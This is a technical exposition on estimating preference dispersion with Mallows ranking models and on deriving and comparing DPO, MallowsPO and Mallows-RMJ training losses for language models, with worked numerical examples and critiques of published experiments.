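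Bradley-Terry can recover the wrong ranking when labels are spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C, D, and judges follow Mallows-RMJ, preferring the higher-ranked response 80% of the time in every pair. If they compare only B with C, C with D, and A with D, Bradley-Terry fits all three results perfectly with rewards of 1.39 for A, 2.77 for B, 1.39 for C and 0 for D. It places B above A because B usually beats C, which usually beats D, while A is compared only with D. Adding as many comparisons of A with B as there are for each of the other three pairs restores the correct order.

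## Estimating the dispersion of a prompt

To distinguish disputed prompts from settled ones, a Mallows model needs a value of the dispersion φ for each prompt. Developers can estimate φ from human labels if several people judge the same responses. Most preference datasets have only one label per prompt, so work on language models has instead used a substitute computed from a model's uncertainty.

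### Repeated labels on one pair

Suppose that several judges compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefer the one that is higher in the central ranking. This share is 1/(1 + φ) for any pair under the Mallows-RMJ model and for neighbours under the Kendall Mallows model. Solving for φ gives

φ = (1 − p) / p.

If 8 out of 10 judges agree, φ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Under the rescaled sigmoid of the Spearman Mallows model, the same votes give a φ of 0.5, the square root of 0.25, so a value of φ means little unless the link function is also given.

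Votes from ten judges barely constrain φ. If 8 of the 10 prefer the same response, the exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.44 to 0.97, so φ could be anywhere from 0.03 to its maximum of 1. If 80 of 100 do, the interval for φ narrows to between 0.15 and 0.41. Datasets with several labels per pair typically have three to five. With four judges, the formula can give only three values of φ: 0 for a 4–0 split, 0.33 for 3–1 and 1 for 2–2.

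The estimate of φ also tends to be too low if the same votes decide which response ranks higher. With ten judges choosing at random, the majority's average share corresponds to a φ of 0.61 instead of 1. A developer can avoid this by pooling similar prompts and counting how often two judges agree, which doesn't require knowing the order. Two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 68% implies a p of 0.8 and a φ of 0.25 if p is the same for all pooled pairs.

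Under the Kendall model, the estimate also depends on the rank gap between the two responses, which is unknown for open-ended text. An 80% majority implies a φ of 0.25 if the responses are adjacent in the ranking, 0.44 if one unseen response lies between them, and 0.69 if four do. Labels on several pairs per prompt are safer, because a single pair of equally good responses would give a φ near 1 even if people agree about the other responses.

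### Complete rankings

Judges who rank a whole list of responses provide much more information. For the Kendall Mallows model, maximum likelihood then takes two steps. The central ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings. The estimate of φ is the value at which the model's expected distance from that ranking equals the observed average. For n responses, the expected distance is

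nφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. It rises steadily with φ, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

Suppose 21 judges rank three responses, and 8 of them give the ranking A, B, C. Another 8 give a ranking at distance 1 from it, 4 give one at distance 2, and 1 reverses the whole order. The average distance is (8 + 8 + 3)/21, or 0.905. The formula gives exactly this value at φ = 0.5.

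If the central ranking is known and the true φ is 0.5, ten judges who each rank five responses would narrow the estimate of φ to between about 0.34 and 0.73. This range is still wide, but far narrower than ten votes on a single pair would give.

Finding the central ranking is the hard step for the Kendall distance. For the Spearman distance, sorting the responses by their average rank gives the best-fitting central ranking, and the hard step is estimating φ.

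Wenpin Tang (2018) proves in *Mallows Ranking Models* that under the Kendall model the maximum-likelihood estimate of −log φ is too high on average, whatever the number of rankings, so fits tend to overstate how much the rankings agree. One reason is that an average distance below its expected value raises the estimate by more than one equally far above lowers it. The other is that the fitted central ranking is always at least as close to the data as the true one.

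With few judges, fitting the central ranking to their own rankings can greatly underestimate the dispersion φ. If three judges rank three responses at random, their rankings differ from any ranking chosen in advance by 1.5 reversed pairs on average, but from the best-fitting ranking by only 0.77. A distance of 0.77 corresponds to a φ of 0.41, although the true value is 1.

Tang also bounds the chance that the fitted central ranking is wrong. With enough data, this chance falls exponentially with the number of rankings. Halving it takes about 12 more rankings at φ = 0.5 and about 500 more at φ = 0.9, so the prompts on which people disagree most need many more judges than the rest.

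### A worked case with five models

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) carried out this full procedure in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, but they ranked language models rather than responses to one prompt. Sortition means choosing a representative panel by lottery, as for a citizens' assembly. They trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of different selections of people, including a panel of 145 chosen by sortition. For each of 3,000 questions, GPT-5.2 ranked the answers from these four models and the untrained base model five times, giving 15,000 complete rankings.

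Five models have only 120 possible orders, so Sana and colleagues tried them all and then fitted φ by a one-dimensional search. To check stability, they repeated the fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original rankings. The central ranking was the same every time, with the panel's model first and the base model last.

They report a φ of 0.219, but this is almost certainly −log φ, which would make φ about 0.80. Their own win rates point strongly that way:

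| Comparison | If φ = 0.219 | If −log φ = 0.219 | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Third over fourth | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| First over fourth | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The results for smaller models fit the same reading. The reported value rises from 0.144 for models with 1 billion parameters to 0.163 at 3 billion and 0.219 at 8 billion, while the differences between the models also grow. If these values were φ, rankings would have become less consistent as those differences grew.

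φ and −log φ are easy to confuse because Tang and others call −log φ the dispersion parameter. A reported value above 1 must be −log φ. If the value is below 1, the safest way to tell which one it is is to check it against a win rate between neighbouring responses in the ranking.

A φ of 0.80 means that the rankings were not far from random, with about 4.1 of the 10 pairs reversed on average, compared with 5 for random rankings. The central ranking was still stable because there were so many rankings. Most of the dispersion came from differences between questions. When GPT-5.2 ranked the same five answers twice, the two rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs, whereas two independent draws from the fitted model would agree on only 52%. The φ for the whole dataset is therefore much higher than the φ within each question. To estimate the dispersion of a prompt, a developer would have to fit each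 question separately, using rankings from many people instead of repeated rankings from one AI judge.

The bootstrap also treated the five rankings of each question as independent, so it probably made the result look somewhat more certain than it was.

### Changing the number of responses

A φ estimated from five responses doesn't carry over to fifty. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, show that under the Kendall model with a fixed φ, rankings become more and more alike as the list grows. The expected number of reversed pairs grows at most in proportion to the length of the list, while the total number of pairs grows roughly with its square. Keeping the share of reversed pairs constant requires a higher φ for longer lists:

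| Responses | Pairs reversed at φ = 0.5 | φ that keeps 25% of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 4% | 0.90 |

Real rankings are closer to the last column. Boehmer and colleagues grouped each country's daily Spotify charts by month, treating each month as one set of rankings. φ was about 0.6 for sets that ranked 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for those that ranked 160. But a measure of disagreement that adjusts for list length stayed roughly constant, both for these charts and for rankings of American football teams and Tour de France cyclists.

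They therefore recommend a normalised parameter, equal to twice the expected share of reversed pairs. It is 0 when all rankings are identical and 1 when they are random, for any number of items. In one of their examples, a company asks people to rank 5 conventional adverts and, separately, 25 provocative ones. It estimates φ at 0.5 for the conventional adverts and 0.9 for the provocative ones, and concludes that the provocative adverts divide opinion much more. On the normalised scale the values are about 0.50 and 0.70, so the difference is half as large.

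Whether to adjust φ for the length of the list depends on how the added items compare with the existing ones. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that a fixed φ may suit lists of the best smartphones, where each addition is probably worse than everything already listed. But if a developer samples more responses to a prompt from the same language model, the new ones will rank between existing ones, so φ has to rise. The simplest precaution is to use the same number of responses for every prompt and generate them in the same way. The Mallows-RMJ model doesn't have this problem, because its expected share of reversed pairs is φ/(1 + φ) for a list of any length.

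The estimated dispersion can also depend on how much of each ranking the fit uses. Tang analysed 15,449 ballots, many of them incomplete, from the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, which had five candidates. The estimate of φ fell from 0.63 using only first places to 0.49 using all five places. Part of the drop is probably because he fitted a version of the model for infinitely many items. With only five candidates, voters have little choice left at the lower places, and in such a model this lowers φ as if voters agreed more.

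### The entropy proxy

Chen and colleagues estimate −log φ(x) without collecting extra labels. They use the entropy of a language model's next-token predictions, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and log k if all k tokens in its vocabulary are equally likely. The model can be the pretrained one or the version fine-tuned on example answers.

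For each prompt, they run this model over the chosen and the rejected response and add up the entropy of its prediction at each position. They average the two totals and divide by N log k, where N is the number of tokens in the longer response, to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. The estimate is

−φ* × log(normalised entropy),

where φ* is a constant that makes the estimates average 1 over the dataset. Despite its symbol, φ* is not a dispersion parameter. Setting the average to 1 matches plain DPO, in which every prompt has a factor of 1.

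As an illustration, take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for which log k is 10.8, and a dataset of three prompts:

| Prompt | Entropy per token | Normalised entropy | −log | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | 0.5 | 0.046 | 3.07 | 1.46 |
| An explanation | 1.5 | 0.139 | 1.98 | 0.94 |
| A creative task | 3.0 | 0.277 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

The values of −log average 2.11, so φ* is 1/2.11, or 0.47. The method then treats the fact as the prompt on which people agree most.

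The form of the proxy comes from its two extremes. Chen and colleagues expect the model to put all its probability on one token when φ is near 0 and to spread it evenly across tokens when φ is near 1. This argument does not determine the shape of the curve between the extremes, and they describe the link as qualitative.

They checked the proxy on synthetic data. They drew rankings from a Kendall Mallows model with a known φ, took the top item of each ranking as the winner and the bottom item as the loser, and put the entropies of the winners and losers into the formula. They report that the result matches the true dispersion. The exact entropies for five items, with φ* chosen to give the right answer at φ = 0.5, show a looser match:

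| φ | True −log φ | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

The proxy gets the order right but exaggerates the differences. More importantly, the check used the entropy of the judges' own choices, which necessarily rises with their dispersion. The check involved no language model, so it doesn't test whether a model's uncertainty about tokens follows people's disagreement about responses.

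### Estimates on film reviews and dialogues

Chen and colleagues calculated the proxy for two datasets. In the IMDB dataset, where a model must continue the opening of a film review and make it positive, almost all the estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The estimates are more spread out and skewed in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which contains dialogues with an assistant on many subjects. Chen and colleagues conclude that preferences are fairly uniform on IMDB and more dispersed on HH.

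The distributions alone don't support this conclusion. Because the average is always 1, a narrow distribution shows only that the prompts have similar dispersion. The IMDB distribution would look the same whether people agreed about every review or about none. A dataset of only arithmetic and a dataset of only travel advice would also both average 1, so estimates from different datasets are not comparable.

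The HH examples that Chen and colleagues print are mostly plausible. Prompts with low estimates, which should be the disputed ones, include requests for ideas on reusing old magazines, fun things to do in the ocean, and advice on becoming a world-famous writer. Prompts with high estimates include questions about the capital of Kentucky and the city where China's Summer Palace stands.

Other examples suggest that the proxy partly measures how easily the model can predict a reply, which is not evidence that people would agree on which of two replies is better. One dialogue with a high estimate ends with the user thanking the assistant for information, so a polite reply is easy to predict. A question about why cartoon characters usually have four fingers gets a low estimate, perhaps only because an explanation can take many forms.

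### When entropy and disagreement come apart

The proxy relies on a model being uncertain where people disagree, but its entropy can be high where people agree and low where they disagree. If a model is equally likely to answer "Frankfort", "It's Frankfort" or "The capital is Frankfort", its entropy over these answers is log 3, or 1.10, although everyone agrees on the capital. If it names New York as the best US city 99% of the time, its entropy is about 0.06, however divided people are. In a long response, most tokens concern grammar and phrasing, so the few that express a contested choice have little influence on the average.

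Differences in response length can also distort the estimate. The formula divides by the length of the longer response, but the shorter one has no predictions beyond its end. If the code counts these missing terms as zero, the difference in length lowers the normalised entropy and makes the prompt look more settled. In the example above, halving the length of one response to the explanation prompt would raise the prompt's estimate from 0.94 to 1.07. In the annotator studies described earlier, differences in length and detail were the most common apparent cause of disagreement, so this error would often make prompts look more settled when annotators disagree about them.

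How to estimate φ also depends on whose disagreement it is meant to describe. Tang and Feng adapt the entropy proxy for the Mallows-RMJ model, but a reward model labels their training data, so repeated labels would always agree and φ would be 0 for every prompt. Chen and colleagues also use a reward model to label the data in their Llama 3 experiments. In both cases, the proxy may still be a useful guide to how strongly to train on each prompt, but it does not estimate the noise in the labels.

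Chen and colleagues leave a more accurate proxy for dispersion to future work. A developer can test the existing proxy on prompts that have several human labels by comparing it with the rate at which pairs of judges agree. The correlation is informative within one kind of prompt, such as requests for advice. Across all prompts, it could arise merely because factual questions have both predictable wording and agreed answers. If the proxy fails this test, the developer could instead train a small network to predict agreement directly from the prompt's text, though this requires several labels on at least some prompts.

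## Training a language model with each preference model

To train a language model with a preference formula, a developer turns the formula into a loss, a number computed for each label and minimized during training. The losses for DPO, MallowsPO and the Mallows-RMJ method are derived from the same objective, but each uses a different preference formula.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Training on reward alone would push a language model towards whatever text scores highest. Developers therefore also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model they started with. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives response y to a prompt, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The standard objective is to maximise

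average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from the model being trained. It is 0 if the two models are identical, and about 3 if the model being trained gives its typical response 20 times the probability that the reference model does. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the sum of these products, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

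π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

With this expression in place of the reward, the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so π* maximizes the objective.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) questions the objective. With more data, a developer should need the reference model less, so β should shrink towards zero. But as β approaches zero, exp(r/β) puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, which is a poor result for a language model. A fixed β avoids this but keeps pulling the model towards the reference model however much data there is.

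RLHF approaches π* by reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the reward instead. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Call log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the log-ratio of a response, and let Δ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The reward margin is then m = βΔ, and the DPO loss for one label is

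loss = −log σ(m).

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with rewards computed from the language model's own probabilities. Suppose judges prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the reward margin is log 4, or 1.39, which requires a log-ratio gap of 13.9. The odds of the model writing A instead of B then rise by a factor of about a million. For a response of 200 tokens, this amounts to making each token about 7% more likely.

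### Central ranks in place of rewards

Chen and colleagues keep the objective and its solution but define the reward as the negative of a response's rank in the central ranking. The difference in reward between two responses is then their rank gap, which equals βΔ under that solution. They replace the rank gap in each link function with the margin m, so they don't need to find the central ranking beforehand. Tang and Feng make the same substitution for the Mallows-RMJ model.

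| Preference model | Method | Loss for one label |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | DPO | −log σ(m) |
| Spearman Mallows | MallowsPO-θ | −log σ(−2 log φ(x) × m) |
| Kendall Mallows | MallowsPO-φ | −log g(m), where g is the Kendall link with φ = φ(x) |
| Mallows-RMJ, exact | – | −log φ(x) if m < 0, otherwise 0 |
| Mallows-RMJ, smoothed | Mallows-RMJ-PO | −log φ(x) × σ(−m) |

The exact RMJ loss comes from the negative logarithm of a label's probability, which is log(1 + φ) if the label agrees with the central ranking and log(1 + φ) − log φ if it doesn't. The developer fixes φ(x) before training, so log(1 + φ) does not depend on the language model and can be dropped. This leaves a fixed penalty of −log φ (0.69 at φ = 0.5 and 2.30 at φ = 0.1) for every label that contradicts the language model's current order. Because a step function gives training no gradient to follow, Tang and Feng replace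 it with the sigmoid σ(−m).

In the derivation, m is a whole number because ranks are, but none of the losses requires whole numbers or equal spacing. The margin between two responses can settle at 0.3 or 2.7, and two responses can share a place in the ranking. If training did produce a model with ranks as rewards, neighbours in the central ranking would have margins of exactly 1. With β = 0.1, each place down the ranking would then divide a response's probability, relative to the reference model, by e^10, or about 22,000.

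This change preserves parts of the Mallows model. Each prompt still has one underlying order of responses, so preferences can't form a cycle. Each prompt also has its own φ(x), and the Kendall loss keeps its distinctive curve. But the equal spacing is lost, so the developer has to supply φ(x) for the Spearman loss.

### Smoothing the Kendall link

The Kendall link has a jump at a margin of 0. This is a problem for training because every pair has that margin at the first step, when the model is identical to the reference model and every log-ratio is 0. Both of Chen and colleagues' smoothings remove the jump.

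The sigmoid smoothing, σ(−log φ(x) × m), is the Spearman link with −log φ(x) in place of −2 log φ(x). A smoothed Kendall run with β = 0.2 is therefore identical to a Spearman run with β = 0.1, and a developer who tunes β can reach the same models with either. Chen and colleagues conclude that MallowsPO-θ is MallowsPO-φ with this approximation.

The polynomial smoothing changes the link only between margins of −ε and ε. Chen and colleagues suggest setting ε either to 0.1 or to −2 log φ(x), which is 1.39 at φ = 0.5. The choice has a large effect at the start of training. If φ = 0.5 and the cubic curve matches the link's value and slope at both ends, then with ε = 0.1 the size of the gradient with respect to the margin starts at 1.95, nearly four times DPO's 0.50, and falls to 0.20 by the edge of the interval. With β = 0.1, a pair reaches that edge when its log-ratio gap is only 1. Every label,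 right or wrong, therefore produces a large gradient at first and a small one soon after. With ε = 1.39, the gradient starts at 0.35, the same as under the sigmoid smoothing, and declines gradually.

### The prompt weight as a larger β

The Spearman loss for a label is −log σ(c(x) × β × Δ), where c(x) = −2 log φ(x). Since c(x) and β appear only as a product, MallowsPO-θ is DPO with a separate coefficient c(x)β for each prompt. Raising this coefficient has two opposing effects.

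At the start of training, the gradient with respect to Δ is proportional to c(x)β, so prompts with a larger c(x) change the model faster. But β is also the price of leaving the reference model, and a higher price means a smaller move in the end. If a share p of judges prefers A to B, the average loss is lowest when σ(c(x)βΔ) equals p, which gives

Δ = log(p/(1 − p)) / (c(x)β).

For a preference of 0.8 and β = 0.1:

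| c(x) | Average push on the log-ratio gap at the start | Best log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.039 | 10.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.030 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 19.8 |

At first, the push is almost twice as strong for the prompt with more estimated agreement (c = 1.3) as for the prompt with less (c = 0.7). The two pushes are equal at a gap of about 6.5. After that, the model moves faster on the prompt with less agreement and ends further from the reference model on that prompt.

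Chen and colleagues describe c(x) mainly as a weight that gives more importance to preference pairs from prompts on which people agree. That describes the gradient early in training. The other effect of c(x) is a larger penalty for moving away from the reference model on prompts with more agreement. This follows from a later proposition in their paper, which shows that MallowsPO-θ solves the original objective with the reward divided by c(x), or equivalently with the KL term multiplied by c(x). (They describe the reward as "weighted by c(x)", but their formula divides by it.)

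The division makes sense if the estimates of c(x) are right, because p then differs between prompts too. For two responses one place apart in the central ranking, the Spearman link implies that 79% of judges prefer the higher one if c is 1.3, and 67% if c is 0.7. Plain DPO turns these percentages into log-ratio gaps of 13 and 7, while MallowsPO-θ gives both pairs a gap of 10. MallowsPO-θ thus removes the effect of agreement among judges, so the model moves equally far for equal rank gaps.

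The method therefore follows settled preferences less strongly than DPO does and disputed ones more strongly, which is roughly the opposite of what "more weight" suggests. If the 67% reflects careless judging of that prompt, correcting for the noise is sensible. If a third of users really prefer the other response, the correction makes the model favour the majority as firmly as it would on a question with much less disagreement.

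### One label per pair

These best gaps exist only if p can be determined from the labels. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever the value of c(x), so c(x) affects only how fast the gap grows.

In an idealised calculation, gradient descent adjusts the gap of each pair separately, with β = 0.1 and one label for each pair. The gap for the pair with c = 1.3 stays larger than the gap for the pair with c = 0.7 until both reach about 20, after which it is smaller. The gap at which they cross is inversely proportional to β, so it is about 200 at β = 0.01, the value with which both DPO and MallowsPO did best in Chen and colleagues' Llama 3 experiments. In a short run with one label for each pair, c(x) therefore probably works much as they describe in their account of extra weight.

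Real training falls between the two cases. One network handles all the prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can act like repeated labels on one prompt and stop the gaps from growing. The more the network can memorise individual pairs, the less this helps.

DPO's loss has no minimum, which is a known weakness. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's regularization toward the reference model applies only at the optimal solution and doesn't constrain the steps on the way there. They say this is why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF, where the KL penalty is part of the reward throughout training. *Beyond RLHF* cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO may converge to a degenerate distribution, and it proposes adding an explicit KL penalty to this kind of loss. The Mallows factor doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying the margin by any positive number still leaves the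 loss without a minimum.

### Gradients and wrong labels

The losses also differ in how strongly a label affects the model once the model's implied rewards favour one response. This strength is the size of the gradient with respect to the margin m, which is σ(−m) for DPO, c(x) × σ(−c(x)m) for MallowsPO-θ, and −log φ(x) × σ(m) × σ(−m) for smoothed RMJ. A negative margin means that these rewards favour the rejected response.

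| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| MallowsPO-θ, c = 1.3 | 1.274 | 0.650 | 0.026 |
| MallowsPO-θ, c = 0.7 | 0.624 | 0.350 | 0.076 |
| Kendall, φ = 0.5, polynomial smoothing | 0.409 | 0.347 or 1.95 | 0.079 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | 0.439 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| Smoothed RMJ, −log φ = 1 | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.045 |

The two values for the Kendall loss at zero are for the wide and narrow intervals. The row with random answers uses the allowance for mistakes from the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots.

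The pattern in the last row comes from how each loss uses the sigmoid σ(m), which is the probability of the observed label under the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Smoothed RMJ minimises 1 minus the probability, which can't exceed 1, multiplied by a weight for the prompt.

This matters most for mislabelled pairs. Suppose the model has correctly learned to favour A by a margin of 3, but an annotator picked B by mistake, so the margin for that label is −3. Under DPO, the mistaken label has a gradient weight of 0.953, about as much as 20 correct labels at 0.047 each. Under smoothed RMJ, its weight is 0.045, the same as that of one correct label.

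For any margin, the RMJ losses of a label and its opposite add up to a constant. Flipping 20% of labels at random therefore shrinks the average gradient to 60% of its clean value but doesn't change its direction. With DPO, if everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels are wrong, the margin stops at 1.39, because DPO fits the wrong labels as if they reflected genuine disagreement.

As a trade-off, smoothed RMJ also weakens the gradient from correct labels when the model is wrong, because a wrong label and a wrong model produce the same loss. If the model mistakenly favours B by a margin of 3, a correct label for A has a gradient of only 0.045, about 1/21 of its size under DPO. If the model favours B by 6, the fraction is about 1/400. All pairs start at a margin of zero, where the RMJ gradient is strongest, so few should get stuck at the outset. The risk is greatest for pairs that other examples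 push the wrong way early in training.

The smoothing also breaks the link with a probability model. If a share p of judges prefers A, the average loss before weighting is

p − (2p − 1) × σ(m),

which falls without end as m grows, for any majority. A majority of 51% pushes the model in the same direction as one of 99%, only more slowly, and repeated labels never produce a finite gap. By contrast, a true Mallows-RMJ model with φ = 0.25 predicts that 80% of judges prefer the higher-ranked response, and no more. This also means that the prompt weight behaves differently here. It stands outside the sigmoid, so it can't act as a larger β. It only makes the steps larger for prompts with more agreement, and the description of it as extra weight is accurate throughout training.

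Tang and Feng say the DPO gradient concentrates on mistakes, while theirs concentrates on close comparisons, which they consider harder and more informative. The resistance to wrong labels in the table comes from the sigmoid that replaced the step function, and any other preference model trained with a bounded loss of this shape would have it too. Tang and Feng suggest that it comes from using only the order of responses, but the exact RMJ loss also uses only the order and has no usable gradient.

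### Best-of-several and top-k choices

Where judges see more than two responses, the Mallows-RMJ model still has a simple formula. The probability that a judge picks a given response from a set is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of responses in the set that the central ranking puts above it. The smoothed loss for picking one winner is therefore a sum over its rivals:

loss = −log φ(x) × Σ σ(−m_i),

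where m_i is the winner's margin over rival i. The set can be larger for some prompts than for others.

The corresponding extension of DPO uses the first draw of the Plackett-Luce model, which economists call multinomial logit. Its loss is minus the logarithm of exp(r) for the winner divided by the sum of exp(r) over the whole set. The two losses spread their effort differently. Take a winner with three rivals, one that the model wrongly puts ahead by 3, one level with the winner, and one behind by 3:

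| Winner's margin over the rival | −3 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the rival, multinomial logit | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Push against the rival, smoothed RMJ | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.045 |

Multinomial logit spends nearly all its effort on the rival that the model has wrong. Smoothed RMJ spends most on the tie.

Judges can also rank their top k responses and leave the rest unordered. If the best two of five are A and B, the smoothed loss is −log φ(x) times

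4σ(−m_AB) + σ(−m_BC) + σ(−m_BD) + σ(−m_BE),

where m_AB is A's margin over B, and so on. The 4 is what the reverse major index adds for a reversal between first and second place out of five. If the judge ranks the top four of five, the successive comparisons have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. The loss never compares A directly with C, D or E, so A's lead over them has to come through B. Splitting the same top-two choice into ordinary pairs for DPO would produce seven comparisons with equal weight.

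### The generalised ΨPO objective

Azar and colleagues introduced ΨPO, which replaces the reward in the objective with a function Ψ of the probability that a response is preferred to another drawn from a fixed source. With Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid, ΨPO reduces to DPO. No single Ψ can invert a link function that changes with the prompt, so Chen and colleagues multiply Ψ by a factor f(x). For the Spearman loss, f(x) = 1/c(x) cancels the prompt's factor and leaves the rank gap. For the Kendall loss, they use the inverse of the Kendall link as Ψ and also set f(x) to −1/log φ(x), which seems to count φ twice. The inverse link already returns the rank gap, so f(x) should be 1. Their factor would be right for the sigmoid-smoothed version, with the log-odds as Ψ. Raheja and Pochhi use the name ΨPO for a different loss, a convex function of the margin m, such as −log σ(m)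 for DPO. The smoothed RMJ loss also depends on the labels only through m, but it isn't convex, so it doesn't fit their definition.

### Adding the weight to DPO, IPO or SimPO

Chen and colleagues also add their dispersion factor to two relatives of DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithm with a squared error and aims for a margin of exactly 1. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) has no reference model. It compares β times the average log-probability per token of each response, and asks the chosen response to lead by a target γ. Chen and colleagues say only that they adapt the idea of the dispersion index to these methods, but the natural adaptation is to multiply the margin, as in MallowsPO-θ. With u for SimPO's difference in scores:

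| Method | Usual loss | Loss with the prompt weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | −log σ(c(x) × m) |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | (c(x) × m − 1)² |
| SimPO | −log σ(u − γ) | −log σ(c(x) × u − γ) |

A developer with a working implementation needs four changes:

1. Before training, estimate −log φ(x) for every prompt, from human labels or from the entropy of the starting model.
2. Scale the estimates to average 1 over the dataset and use them as c(x), so that the old β remains a reasonable starting point. Multiplying by 2 as well, as the Spearman formula suggests, would double β for the whole run.
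3. In each training step, compute m or u as usual and multiply it by c(x) before applying the loss.
4. Keep c(x) fixed. In DPO, a larger c(x) lowers the loss of every pair whose margin is already positive, so a c(x) that training could adjust would tend to grow without limit on prompts the model already gets right.

The weight c(x) affects each method differently. IPO's loss rises again once the margin passes the target, so it has a best gap even with one label per pair. With β = 0.1, that gap is 7.7 at c = 1.3 and 14.3 at c = 0.7, so the trained model stays nearer the reference model on prompts with more agreement. SimPO has no reference model, and the weight changes its target lead from γ to γ/c(x). Multiplying all of u − γ by c(x) instead would keep the target fixed. Multiplying the whole loss by c(x), just as the RMJ method multiplies its loss by −log φ(x), would change only the size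 of the steps and not the targets of any of the three methods.

*β-DPO* (2024) also replaces DPO's single fixed β with a dynamic one. In the DPO loss, any rule that sets β for each prompt also sets c(x), so such a method has the same formula as MallowsPO-θ and differs in where the values come from. MallowsPO-θ takes them from an estimate of how far people agree about the prompt and fixes them before training. Changing β during training also changes the log-ratio gap that training aims for. For a preference of 0.8, the best gap is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 6.9 at β = 0.2, so doubling β partway through would pull a pair that had already reached its best gap halfway back to the reference model.

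## How models trained with each compare

In published experiments, models trained with a Mallows loss usually beat models trained with DPO. Most of the gains are small, and the largest ones shrink or vanish when the results are corrected for response length or scored by a different judge. The judges were language models, reward models and, in one case, a sentiment classifier, so none of the results directly measures human preference.

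### Sixteen comparisons of five options

Chen and colleagues began with a bandit, a problem in which a program chooses among options, called arms, that give random rewards. Their five arms had average rewards of 15.5, 16.5, 16.5, 14.95 and 1.03. They compared two arms by drawing a reward from each, and the arm with the larger reward won. They trained DPO and the Kendall version of MallowsPO on the same 16 comparisons, with φ set to 0.05.

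The Kendall version earned more reward than DPO at the same KL divergence, and its best result over all values of β was also higher. When β was small, DPO put nearly all its probability on one arm, while the Kendall version kept some probability on several good arms.

Of the 16 comparisons, arm 1 appeared in six and won five, and the best Bradley-Terry fit puts its reward 0.91 above those of arms 2 and 3. At β = 0.05, DPO's best solution therefore multiplies the odds of arm 1 over either of them by e^18.2, or about 80 million, although arm 1's actual average reward is lower. Under the Kendall link, the probability of a win jumps to 0.72 as soon as one arm's reward exceeds another's, so even a tiny margin is enough to predict a win. With the exact Kendall link, the best fit puts arm 1's reward about 0.1 above arm 4's, compared with 1.8 under Bradley-Terry.

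A φ of 0.05 helps when data are scarce, but this isn't evidence that the Kendall model describes the preferences better. That φ implies near-perfect agreement, whereas any two of arms 1, 2 and 3 beat each other exactly half the time in the long run. The badly wrong φ gave good results here because it kept the model from fitting a small sample too closely.

### Film reviews and dialogues

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using an existing set of IMDB preference pairs, and scored its output with a sentiment classifier. The Spearman version performed much like DPO. The Kendall version reached the same accuracy at a lower KL divergence from the starting model.

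Chen and colleagues attribute the first result to low dispersion in this task. A simpler explanation is that nearly every prompt had a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, which makes the Spearman loss almost identical to DPO's. For the same reason, the Kendall version's advantage probably comes more from the shape of its link function than from differences between prompts.

The dialogue experiment is the only one of their language-model tests that clearly used human preference labels. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset, then tested it on held-out HH prompts and on two datasets with other kinds of questions. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, in both orders. A response won if it won both times, or won once and tied once, and a tie counted as half a win. These are the win rates against DPO with the same β:

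| Test prompts | β | Spearman version | Kendall version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 0.1 | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| Anthropic HH | 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

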